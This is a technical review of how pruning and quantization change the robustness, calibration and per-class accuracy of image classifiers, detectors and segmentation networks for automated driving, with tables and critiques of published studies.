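In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruned classifiers could keep their overall accuracy while doing worse on a small set of images. These images were often atypical or noisy, and people found them hard too. Accuracy fell most on kinds of images that were rare in the training data, as expected if pruning removes filters like filter B in the earlier example. Hooker's team also tested a pruned ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network's accuracy fell by as much as 40% on these images but stayed high on clean ones.

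In *Beyond Test Accuracy*, Schwaiger, Schwienbacher and Roscher (2022) compared pruning with PTQ on three classifiers: LeNet-5 with about 62,000 weights, SqueezeNet with 750,000 and ResNet-18 with 11 million. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, then applied 8-bit PTQ, PTQ with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, pruning by weight magnitude, and pruning combined with 8-bit PTQ. The most heavily pruned network lost 72.5% of its weights.

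Schwaiger and colleagues excluded about half of the 4-bit networks, which had degraded severely. In the rest, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but up to 7.5% of the predicted labels changed after pruning. Accuracy on individual classes changed by up to 15 points. On the CIFAR-10 test set, 7.5% is 750 images. If 350 correct labels become wrong, 260 wrong labels become correct and 140 wrong labels change to other wrong ones, accuracy drops by 0.9 points. A list of the reference model's mistakes would then omit 350 of the compressed model's mistakes.

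In *Beyond Test Accuracy*, Schwaiger and colleagues found no systematic bias against particular classes. This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding about rare images, but half of their evidence came from CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class and so could not show harm to a rare class. Without a pattern, a team also cannot predict which classes to recheck. *The Effects of Model Compression on the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2021 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, likewise found that mean accuracy hid unequal effects on classes as networks were pruned and quantized step by step.

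The Fraunhofer group also compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a prediction. The maps changed by about 7.5% on average, even where accuracy stayed nearly the same. This result is hard to interpret, and the group questions how much such maps reveal.

Pruning a network can change its predictions less than training a new one from scratch. In *Lost in Pruning* (2021), Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues at MIT added random noise to test images and counted how often two networks gave the same label. Pruned versions of ResNet-20 agreed with their original more often than a second, unpruned ResNet-20 trained from scratch did. However, engineers know that a newly trained network needs full testing, whereas they may treat a pruned one as the network they have already tested.

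### Calibration can improve while accuracy falls

A car can slow down when its perception network is unsure, provided that the stated confidence is meaningful. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), engineers sort n predictions into bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, so values from different studies are not directly comparable.

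Suppose a reference model has a confidence of 0.95 on every image and classifies 85% of them correctly, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. If pruning lowers its confidence to 0.72 and its accuracy to 70%, its ECE falls by 80% to 0.02, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

*DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness* (Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues, 2023) reports tests at the car supplier ZF of three ways to prune filters from VGG16, a classifier with 71.26% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The three methods were HRank, the L1 norm and soft filter pruning, which sets low-ranked filters to zero during training but lets later training steps restore them. Accuracy began to fall significantly at a compression rate of 25% with the L1 norm and soft filter pruning, and at 55% with HRank.

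At 50% compression, HRank lowered accuracy by 2.14% and the ECE by 35%, from 12.61% to about 8.2%. At 70% compression, the ECE was 77% below the original, but accuracy had dropped further. With the other two methods, the ECE rose rapidly once accuracy began to fall. Mantowksy and colleagues could not explain why HRank behaved differently.

They argue that the confidence of a heavily pruned network with a low ECE at least better reflects its weakness. That is a benefit, but engineers can get it without pruning. Dividing all the class scores by a temperature above 1, as in distillation, lowers the confidence without changing any predicted label. A fair test would compare the pruned network with a reference model corrected in this way.

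The ZF paper contains no tests with noise, blur or fog, although it describes its subject as robustness. It measures calibration and how similar the saliency maps are before and after pruning. The correlation between the maps stayed nearly constant up to 55% compression with HRank but declined steadily with the other methods. HRank therefore preserved more of VGG16's behavior on clean images. The paper gives no schedule for fine-tuning after pruning, and the schedule could affect the results.

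Mantowksy and colleagues repeated the calibration test on the object detector SSD, trained on everyday photographs. Pruning 25% with HRank lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by nearly 10% and accuracy by less than 1%. They calculated the ECE only from boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3. If pruning lowers the confidence for a pedestrian from 0.35 to 0.25, the box is no longer counted, and the ECE may improve. A detector's ECE is therefore useful only together with its miss rate.

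### Pruned networks on corrupted images

Engineers at Continental, another supplier, and two German universities tested calibration and corruption robustness together. Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, trained VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs (passes through the training data). They pruned them by 10% to 70%, fine-tuned them for 40 more epochs and ran each experiment three times. Their robustness score is mean performance under corruption (mPC), the average accuracy over all types and severities of corruption:

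mPC = (1/C) Σ_c (1/S) Σ_s P(c, s)

P(c, s) is the accuracy under corruption c at severity s, and C and S are the numbers of corruptions and severities. Mitra and colleagues report it separately for each severity.

Pruning individual weights lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) at every pruning ratio. Pruning filters by L1 norm kept the ECE at or below the original level at pruning ratios up to 50%. Channel pruning pushes the scaling factors of unneeded channels toward zero during training and then removes those channels. It kept the ECE at or below the original level up to 40% on VGG-19 and 50% on ResNet-164. On corrupted images, the pruned networks were about as accurate as the originals or better, except that ResNet-164 became less accurate once channel pruning reached about 60%.

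Mitra and colleagues' detailed results suggest that pruning usually does no harm to corruption robustness, a weaker claim than the substantial improvement they report in their abstract. Their pruning ratios can also mislead, because in ResNet-110 they removed filters only from the first layer of each block in the first third of the network. With the standard layout of 16, 32 and 64 channels, the 70% setting removes only about 3% of all the weights, which is unlikely to do much damage.

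Corruption had a far larger effect than pruning. Accuracy fell from above 90% on clean images to below 55% at the highest severity, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by more than 400%.

Liebenwein and colleagues found clear losses. They pruned in rounds and retrained the network with its full original schedule after each one. They then measured the largest share of weights they could remove before accuracy fell more than 0.5 points below the unpruned network's, both on clean images and under each type of corruption at medium severity.

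| Network and dataset | Ranking metric | Removable, clean images | Removable, average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Weight magnitude | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | L1 norm of filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Weight magnitude | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | L1 norm of filters | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | Weight magnitude | 98.0% | 95.7% |
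| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | L1 norm of filters | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weight magnitude | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | L1 norm of filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The averages don't show how much the pruning limit varied between corruptions. For ResNet-20, JPEG artefacts hardly changed the limit, but several kinds of noise reduced it to almost zero, so any amount of pruning could do damage. A team that tested only on clean images would miss this and prune to about 85%.

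Besides the two metrics in the table, Liebenwein and colleagues tested SiPP, which ranks single weights, and PFP, which ranks filters. Both multiply each weight by the activation it receives on a small batch of images. These metrics did not prevent the losses. Beyond any loss on clean images, the extra error from corruption was up to about 2 percentage points higher than in the unpruned ResNet-20 with weight pruning, and up to about 3 points higher with filter pruning. Activations on ordinary images are evidently not enough to identify the weights that matter in noise.

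Training on corrupted images helped. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine corruptions in training and retraining, they could again remove about 85% of ResNet-20's weights, as judged on other corruptions, although the limit remained much lower for some of these. The test was fairly easy because the training and test corruptions both included noise, blur, weather and digital faults. The researchers point out that a completely different kind of disturbance might cause larger losses.

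Their advice is not to prune if the input may change unexpectedly, and to prune only moderately if engineers know some of the changes in advance. Taken literally, this would rule out pruning for almost any car. But a team whose network does not fit on the chip cannot use it as it is, so the useful comparison is between the pruned network and a smaller one trained from scratch, at the same latency and on the same corrupted images.

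### Why the pruning studies disagree

The effect of pruning on robustness depends partly on the procedure. Diffenderfer and colleagues pruned five VGG and ResNet classifiers with six procedures at five levels from 50% to 95%, with five training runs for each combination. Two common procedures, pruning once before fine-tuning and pruning gradually during training, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, especially at high pruning levels.

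The other four methods follow the "lottery ticket" idea that a large network contains a small one that can do the same task alone. Two of them repeat the training after each round of pruning, with the learning rate reset to its early value, and one also resets the remaining weights. Both moderately improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images. The last two never train the weights. They start with random weights and use the training images to decide which to remove. These two gave the largest accuracy gains on corrupted images, although accuracy on clean images was sometimes slightly lower.

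This fits some of the other results. Mitra and colleagues also pruned once and fine-tuned, but they stopped at 70%, before the range in which Diffenderfer and colleagues saw the largest losses. It does not fit the results of Liebenwein and colleagues, whose retraining closely resembles the version that resets only the learning rate. Diffenderfer and colleagues' networks gained robustness with that version, while Liebenwein and colleagues' networks lost some.

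Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that ResNet-20 was too small to have spare capacity. Their untrained networks also kept more robustness at high pruning levels when the original network was larger. The table only partly supports this explanation. WRN16-8 is much larger than ResNet-20, and its limit fell little with weight pruning. But VGG16 has even more weights than WRN16-8, and its limit fell by 17 points. Both networks could do without 98% of their weights on clean images, so the difference did not show in clean accuracy.

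The result also depends on the measure. A pruned network that loses 2 points in Gaussian noise and gains 2 in fog has the same mPC as before if nothing else changes, but by the MIT study's measure it fails the noise test. Separate results for each type of corruption are more useful for a car, because better performance in fog does not help when the camera produces noisy images at night.

Small datasets may also make pruning look better than it is. The Continental and Livermore studies found gains in corruption robustness on CIFAR images, whereas ResNet-18 and the earlier ResNet-50 lost robustness on ImageNet. Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, since Liebenwein and colleagues also found losses on CIFAR-10. But they could remove 85% of VGG16's weights by filter pruning on CIFAR-10 and only 14% of ResNet-18's on ImageNet, which shows how much a small dataset can exaggerate a network's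 spare capacity.

Mitra and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hoffmann and colleagues in which weight pruning preserved more corruption robustness than filter pruning did. This matters for cars because most chips need filter pruning to run faster, whereas the most reassuring evidence comes from pruning individual weights.

### How much of the gain comes from extra training

Mitra and colleagues trained the pruned networks for 40 more epochs and describe no such step for the originals. A pruned network might therefore do better because it trained longer, although the low learning rate in those epochs limits how much the extra training could have helped. Longer training cannot explain the MIT losses, because the pruned networks in that study had several times as much training as the unpruned ones and still did worse under corruption.

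In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) compared 15 combinations of compression methods on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. They adapted ImageNet-trained networks to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pruning removed 50% of the weights, and weight clustering made all the weights in a layer share 16 values. Most steps included up to 30 epochs of fine-tuning, and this extra training probably had a large effect.

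They report mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, they sum a compressed network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for the uncompressed original. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. A value of 90 means about 10% fewer errors than the original, and a value above 100 means more errors. The table shows averages over the three networks, and the size reductions are for CIFAR-10.

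| Version | Size reduction | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 mCE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1.0× | 85.2% | 100 | 69.1% | 100 |
| INT8 PTQ | 4.1× | 84.2% | 105.5 | 64.4% | 109.0 |
| Pruning | 1.6× | 88.2% | 88.0 | 70.1% | 98.0 |
| Pruning, then INT8 | 5.6× | 87.3% | 94.0 | 66.5% | 105.4 |
| Clustering | 4.6× | 87.6% | 89.6 | 69.7% | 96.5 |
| Clustering, then INT8 | 6.4× | 86.6% | 94.4 | 66.3% | 103.6 |
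| QAT | 2.2× | 88.3% | 88.1 | 72.7% | 94.6 |
| QAT, then INT8 | 4.2× | 73.5% | 141.8 | 58.5% | 117.2 |
| Pruning and QAT | 3.1× | 88.3% | 88.9 | 70.5% | 97.1 |
| Pruning and QAT, then INT8 | 5.6× | 88.2% | 88.8 | 70.5% | 97.3 |
| Pruning, clustering and QAT, then INT8 | 8.3× | 87.1% | 92.1 | 68.6% | 101.2 |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that compression generally preserves or improves robustness. On each dataset, 31 of the 45 compressed networks had an mCE of 100 or less. But the only version without fine-tuning, plain INT8 PTQ, was worse than the original on both datasets. The fine-tuned versions often improved on clean images as well, which suggests the originals were not fully trained. Before compression, VGG-19 reached only 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the unpruned VGG networks at Continental exceeded 90%.

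The clean error rates support this reading. Pruning cut the average error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 14.8% to 11.8%, a relative reduction of about 20%, while errors on corrupted images fell by only 12%. A proper control would be an uncompressed network with the same additional training, but Da Silva and colleagues report none.

Comparing networks before and after INT8 conversion is more informative, because conversion involves no further training. Conversion raised the mCE by 3 to 7 points in networks that had only been pruned or clustered, but changed it by less than one point in those that had then gone through QAT. This is good evidence that QAT, which simulates rounding during training, protects performance in noise and fog as well as on clean images.

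QAT on its own is the exception. After conversion, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.3% to 73.5%, and the mCE rose to 141.8. The same conversion worked for networks that had been pruned first, so a software fault seems more likely than a weakness of QAT.

The averages come from only three networks. For pruning on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the mCE is 13.3, slightly more than the average gain of 12. The paper also lists one version of VGG-19 with an mCE of 61.33 and an accuracy of 61.33%, which is probably a misprint. The paper's ranking of methods is therefore less reliable than the pattern in the INT8 conversions.

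### Four-bit networks and an attempt to repair them

With 8 bits, the loss on corrupted images roughly followed the loss on clean ones. At 4 bits, clean accuracy may be a worse guide. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, quantized the weights of several ImageNet classifiers to 4 bits without retraining them. DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, lost 0.91 points on clean images and up to 5.62 on corrupted ones. They then added a small correction to the last layer. If u is the list of features that enters this layer and W its quantized weights, the corrected class scores are

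z = W · u + (α / r) · B · A · u

The matrix A reduces the features to r numbers, and B turns those into one correction for each class. The constant α scales the corrections. B starts at zero, so training begins with the unchanged quantized network. Training updates only A and B, using 5% of the clean ImageNet training images and, optionally, the original network as a teacher. For DeiT-Small, r is 64 and the correction takes 0.34 MB, compared with 26.16 MB for the quantized network and 84.17 MB for the original. The table gives accuracy at the highest severity.

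| Network and corruption | FP32 | 4-bit weights | 4-bit with Recti-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, low contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | 36.52% |
| DeiT-Small, Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | 29.30% |
| DeiT-Small, shot noise | 30.36% | 26.30% | 26.67% |
| DeiT-Small, impulse noise | 32.82% | 28.92% | 29.19% |
| ResNet-50, impulse noise | 19.83% | 19.68% | 27.04% |

The largest loss of accuracy occurred at low contrast, which is also an effect of fog. This fits the argument that bad visibility shrinks the margins between scores. But Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues selected the worst corruptions for these results, so the average loss is smaller. The gap between clean and low-contrast images also depends on how it is measured. Quantization lowered accuracy by six times as many percentage points at low contrast as on clean images, while the number of errors rose by about 5% on clean images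 and 9% at low contrast. The second comparison is closer to the mCE and shows a much smaller gap.

Recti-Q recovered almost half the loss at low contrast but only 7 to 10% of it in noise. ResNet-50 gained 7.37 points in impulse noise, although it had lost only 0.15 to quantization, so retraining the last layer may help in noise with or without quantization. Adding the same correction to the FP32 network would test this, but the paper reports no such test.

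ResNet-50 is also a poor example of a quantized network. Its size fell only from 97.79 to 91.02 MB, so most of its weights evidently kept their original precision. The results therefore provide little evidence about 4-bit convolutional networks. Da Silva and colleagues cite an earlier ImageNet benchmark, RobustMQ, in which networks quantized to fewer bits were less robust to natural corruptions.

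With 3-bit weights, DeiT-Small still reached 73.61% accuracy on clean images, and Recti-Q raised its average accuracy on the four corruptions in the table from 12.05% to 14.24%. With 2-bit weights, clean accuracy fell to 4.61% and Recti-Q had almost no effect. Recti-Q adjusts the last layer, so it can use only the information that the earlier layers still pass on.

All these 4-bit tests used quantized weights and floating-point activations, so they could not show what happens when headlights push an activation beyond the range set during calibration. The INT8 versions in the study by Da Silva and colleagues are closer to what runs on a car chip, but the study tested them on CIFAR images, which contain no night driving.

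Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues see the small correction as a patch that a manufacturer could send to vehicles already on the road. The download would be tiny, but the patch would need substantial testing because it can change any label the network produces.

### What single images and single labels leave out

A CIFAR image usually shows one object that fills much of the frame, whereas a pedestrian 80 m from a camera with 3840×2160 pixels and a 120-degree view is about 24 pixels tall. Unlike a CIFAR classifier, a detector must determine whether an object is present. Compression can make it miss the pedestrian altogether or put the box a metre to one side, and classification accuracy measures neither error. Accuracy also counts all misclassifications equally, but for a car, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is much less serious than mistaking one for empty road.

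The corruptions are also artificial. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but software that adds haze to a flat photograph has no depth information to reproduce this effect. The benchmarks also give each corruption the same weight, though a car may drive in rain every week and in dense fog only twice a year. An mCE of 105 therefore cannot be converted into a number of missed pedestrians per thousand kilometres.

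Finally, these tests score each image separately, so they don't measure whether a network misses the same pedestrian in many consecutive frames. If a compressed network misses 10% of pedestrians in still images, and its misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a given pedestrian in ten consecutive frames is one in ten billion. But a dark coat against a dark wall may cause a miss in every frame, and the network would then miss one pedestrian in ten for a second or longer.

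## Tests of compressed object detectors and segmentation networks on driving data

Compression can make a detector miss an object, misplace its box or lower its confidence below the threshold at which the car acts. Distant objects are the most vulnerable to these errors. If compression shifts every box sideways by 3 pixels, the predicted box for a nearby pedestrian 240 pixels tall and 80 wide still has a 93% overlap with the true box. For a distant pedestrian 24 pixels tall and 8 wide, the overlap falls to 45%. Under the usual requirement of 50% overlap, the distant case counts as one missed pedestrian and one false detection.

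Rounding can also make input positions less precise. Detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, usually cover 54 m in each direction. *LiFT* (2025) points out that 8 bits divide this range into steps of about 40 cm, too coarse for its own lidar detector, which sorts points into cells 15 cm wide. The detector therefore splits each coordinate into a coarse and a fine number.

Quantization can reduce every confidence score to zero. Some recent detectors output box coordinates and confidence scores together, in one array. If the whole array uses a single quantization scale and the coordinates reach 640 pixels, one INT8 step is about 5, so every score between 0 and 1 rounds to zero. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a study of cucumber measurement on small computers, a range conflict of this kind left an INT8 detector with no detections. A team would notice that immediately, but could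 much more easily overlook a loss limited to distant pedestrians.

Detecting distant pedestrians matters most at high speed. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting road users, cites US regulations that require a car at 100 km/h to detect pedestrians from at least 50 m away. Braking from that speed at 8 m/s² takes 48 m, and the delay in the Sony Honda chain adds another 8 m, so a car that first detects a pedestrian at 50 m may not stop in time. In the two datasets that *Descriptor* compares, more than 35% of the labelled people are at most 29 pixels tall.

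In the following made-up example, compression helps with near pedestrians and harms the detection of distant ones.

| Pedestrians | Number | Missed before compression | Missed after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m | 1,600 | 100 | 80 |
| Beyond 50 m | 400 | 120 | 180 |
| All | 2,000 | 220 | 260 |

The miss rate beyond 50 m rises from 30% to 45%, but overall recall drops only from 89% to 87%. If precision stays the same, average precision for pedestrians falls by about 2 points. A gain of 1 point each for cars and trucks then leaves the mAP over the three classes unchanged.

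Segmentation networks, which label every pixel, have a similar problem. They are usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number that either the network or the human label assigns to that class, and mIoU is the average over classes. A pedestrian of 240 × 80 pixels therefore counts as much as a hundred pedestrians of 24 × 8 pixels.

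### Pruned detectors in noise, blur and darkness

Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) ran an early test on driving data in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*. They pruned Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. During training, they gradually set the weights or filters with the smallest norms to zero, up to 95% of individual weights or 70% of filters. They trained each network five times and reported the average.

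Most of their tests used Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street scenes recorded mostly by day and in good weather. They applied 15 artificial corruptions to the test images at medium severity. They also trained a second group of networks with data augmentation, which randomly changed or removed the training images' colours or added blur and noise. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Training | Filters pruned | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital faults |
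|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 35.2 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 15.2 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 33.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary | 70% | 33.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Augmented | None | 36.7 | 19.4 | 12.6 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| Augmented | 50% | 35.2 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| Augmented | 70% | 32.4 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 23.2 |

Cygert and Czyżewski conclude that pruning strongly affects performance in noise and only slightly in blur, but this holds only for the networks trained with augmentation. Pruning 70% of the filters in those networks lowered mAP by 47% in noise, 10% in blur and 12% on clean images. Without augmentation, the same pruning halved mAP in blur and lowered it by 42% in the weather group, but by only 6% on clean images. Every network trained without augmentation failed completely in noise, so pruning could not lower the score further.

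Even with augmentation, the unpruned network kept only about a third of its clean-image score on blurred images. A detector can therefore lose little from pruning and still perform poorly in blur. The weather group also includes changes in brightness and contrast, which were part of the augmentation, so the gain in real fog may be smaller than the gain shown in the table.

To test networks on real night images, Cygert and Czyżewski used EuroCity Persons, a dataset of pedestrians and riders in 31 European cities. They trained only on daytime images. Pruning 70% of the filters lowered mAP from 46.8 to 43.1 by day and from 39.2 to 34.0 at night, relative losses of 8% and 13%. With augmentation, the losses were almost equal, at 8% and 9%. A network with half its filters pruned then scored 39.3 at night, about the same as an unpruned one trained without augmentation. Augmentation lowered daytime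 mAP by about one point, which they attribute to its being too strong.

### Rare classes and the limits of reweighting

Pruning affected classes unequally. To protect rare ones, Cygert and Czyżewski increased the training penalty for errors on them. In the most successful version, the weight of class c is

w(c) = √(t / f(c))

where f(c) is the share of training images that contain the class and t is a constant. A class that appears in 1% of images then counts ten times as much as one that appears in every image. The table compares an unpruned network with networks that lost 70% of their filters, all trained with augmentation. BDD is a more varied driving dataset from Berkeley.

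| Class | Cityscapes, unpruned | Pruned | Pruned, reweighted | BDD, unpruned | Pruned | Pruned, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 39.0 | 36.2 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| Rider | 40.4 | 39.4 | 38.9 | 25.6 | 19.3 | 22.2 |
| Bicycle | 32.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 22.1 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| Motorcycle | 25.6 | 22.1 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 17.9 |
| Car | 57.7 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 38.9 |
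| Truck | 26.5 | 21.0 | 23.3 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| Bus | 49.5 | 43.2 | 47.8 | 41.7 | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| Train | 22.2 | 10.0 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| mAP | 36.7 | 32.4 | 34.3 | 27.9 | 22.8 | 24.6 |

On BDD, the score fell by 5% for cars, 16% for people, 25% for riders and 31% for motorcycles. The drop was thus far larger for the people most vulnerable in a collision than for cars, the most common class. On Cityscapes, the score fell by more than half for trains and by 7% for people. Rarity explains part of this, but Cygert and Czyżewski note that some classes are also harder because they look like others or are often partly hidden.

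Reweighting added 1.9 points of mAP to the pruned Cityscapes network and 0.7 points to the unpruned one. More than half of the 1.9 points came from trains, and the scores for people and riders fell slightly. On BDD, the score for people rose by 1 point and the score for riders by almost 3. A team that wants to protect pedestrians therefore has to check the pedestrian score separately, even after a step meant to help rare classes. When Cygert and Czyżewski pruned individual weights instead of filters, reweighting helped about equally at all pruning levels.

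Some pruned detectors score higher than the original networks. *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) uses the positions of objects to decide which filters to remove. On KITTI, a German driving dataset, one detector pruned this way gained 0.7 points of mAP after losing 70% of its parameters. The method also changes how the network trains before pruning, which may account for the gain. *DM3D* (2024) prunes individual weights in lidar detectors and reports leading results on six networks and three datasets.

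### A multi-task network, step by step

The three-task driving network that Wang and colleagues compressed is called RMT-PPAD. They trained and tested it on BDD100K. Besides protecting channels that any one task needs, their ranking metric penalizes channels on which the tasks conflict. If g and g′ are the average gradients of two task losses for the same channel, the penalty P follows from

sim(g, g′) = g · g′ / (|g| · |g′| + ε)

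P = max(0, −lowest sim among the three pairs of tasks)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a stronger signal in a channel helps detection but harms lane labelling, the gradients have opposite signs, sim is close to −1 and P is close to 1. The pruning score is I − 0.2 · P, where I combines the channel's importance for the three tasks, and the method removes the channels with the lowest scores first. With the published settings, I varies by at most 0.2 among the prunable channels. Channels with a full penalty are therefore pruned before those without a conflict, whatever their importance.

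The importance for each task is the mean absolute value of activation × gradient. In the earlier example with filters A and B, pruning with a metric of this form removed the filter for pedestrians at night. The method therefore protects whole tasks but not rare conditions within a task.

The next table shows the network's results at each step, all as percentages. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on a smaller version of BDD100K with 10,000 training images.

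| Step | Detection recall | Detection mAP at 50% overlap | Drivable area mIoU | Lane line IoU | Lane line pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92.1 | 78.3 | 91.3 | 52.7 | 84.1 |
| Pruned by Taylor metric | 82.5 | 65.2 | 91.1 | 52.4 | 83.4 |
| Pruned with conflict penalty | 86.5 | 72.1 | 91.3 | 52.6 | 83.4 |
| Then distilled from the original | 91.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 52.4 | 83.3 |

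Pruning by the Taylor metric raised the detector's miss rate from 7.9% to 17.5%, while the scores for drivable area and lane lines hardly changed. An average over the three tasks would have hidden much of the increase in missed objects. Distillation brought the miss rate down to 8.2%. The paper does not make clear how much training the pruned networks received without a teacher, so ordinary fine-tuning might have produced part of the improvement.

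On the full dataset, the final network has 23.1 million parameters instead of 34.3 million. Detection recall fell from 95.4% to 94.2%, and mAP from 84.9 to 83.1. The share of missed objects therefore rose by about a quarter, from 4.6% to 5.8%, though Wang and colleagues consider the drop in recall and mAP minor. Drivable area mIoU fell from 92.6 to 92.5 and lane line IoU from 56.8 to 56.4, while pixel accuracy for lanes rose from 84.7 to 85.5.

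The paper gives no scores for pedestrians, distant objects, night, rain or snow. It also doesn't test calibration or the effects of artificial corruptions, adversarial attacks or memory faults. Its only evidence on darkness and bad weather is example pictures. In the night picture, the compressed network misses a lane line that the original detects, and in the snow picture it draws a different-sized box around a truck than the original does. Single pictures cannot show how often such differences occur, but the missed lane line is a good reason to score night images separately.

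### Compressing and training for robustness together

Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, include a chapter on doing both jobs at once, *Joint Optimization for DNN Model Compression and Corruption Robustness*. Its method prunes single weights by magnitude during training and simulates 8-bit rounding at the same time. Each training step uses a clean image and several altered copies. The loss is

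L = CE(label, output for the clean image) + λ · JSD(outputs for all copies)

CE is the cross-entropy. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the outputs for the clean and altered copies are from their average, so the second term trains the network to label all the copies alike. The training images are altered in contrast, colour and sharpness, or with spatter and Gaussian blur. The test images have three types of noise and four other types of blur.

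The table shows results for DeepLabv3+ on 441 Cityscapes images. The compressed versions have 30% of their prunable weights removed and use 8-bit weights.

| Version | Size | Clean mIoU | Average mIoU in noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 237 MB | 69.8 | 44.0 |
| Original with robustness training | 237 MB | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Pruned, then INT8 | 52 MB | 62.6 | 35.8 |
| Robustness training, then pruned, then INT8 | 52 MB | 64.3 | 37.1 |
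| Pruned, then robustness training, then INT8 | 52 MB | 64.8 | 43.4 |
| All three together | 52 MB | 68.1 | 52.5 |

Compressing the network after robustness training removed most of the training's benefit. A milder version of that training had raised the score in noise and blur to 53.7, but the score fell to 37.1 after pruning, fine-tuning on ordinary images and conversion to INT8. INT8 conversion alone lowered the original network's score by less than 3 points, so pruning and fine-tuning probably caused most of the drop. A team that fine-tunes after each compression step should therefore keep the altered images in its training data.

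Fingscheidt and colleagues report that the joint method improves robustness by 8.5 points over an original network that had no robustness training. Compared with an original trained on equally altered images, the compressed network scored 1.4 points lower on clean images and 3.6 points lower in noise and blur. The four compressed versions also ranked in the same order in noise and blur on a synthetic driving dataset, which makes the advantage of joint training more credible. Small differences are less reliable, because the version without robustness training did about 2 points better with 50% pruning than with 30%.

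The chapter doesn't give results for fog, rain or snow, or scores for individual classes. It mentions fog as a reason for the work, but a network that now performs better on noisy images may still fail to label pedestrians in fog.

### INT8 camera detectors

Quantization also makes detectors more sensitive to noise. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. INT8 PTQ lowered mAP on clean images by 7.2 points in the smallest network and 3.1 points in the largest. FP16 had almost no effect.

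The INT8 networks also lost a larger share of their clean mAP to noise than the FP32 networks did. In light noise, the medium-sized network lost 13.3% in FP32 and 17.2% in INT8. In stronger noise, the losses were 31.6% and 36.1%. With blur, the INT8 version lost slightly less, 11.0% against 12.3%. This resembles the pattern that Cygert and Czyżewski found for pruning. The greater sensitivity to noise matters for cars because camera images are noisier in the dark.

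Karimov and colleagues tried to prevent the loss by calibrating with a mixture of clean and degraded images. The results barely changed except in the largest network, where the loss under stronger noise fell from 34.7% to 28.1%, but that network also lost another 1.7 points of mAP on clean images. For three of the other four network sizes, the two calibration sets gave the same clean mAP to four decimal places. The software may have reused one calibration for both, so this test is weak evidence against calibrating with night or fog images.

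Camera networks that estimate positions in three dimensions can lose much more accuracy. PETR is a family of transformer detectors, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from several cameras. *FQ-PETR* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses in them. PETR adds image features, which lie mostly between −4 and 4, to numbers that encode position and range from −130 to 130. With a shared INT8 scale, only three to five useful levels remain for the image features. Rounding the inputs to the attention calculation also shifts attention to the wrong places.

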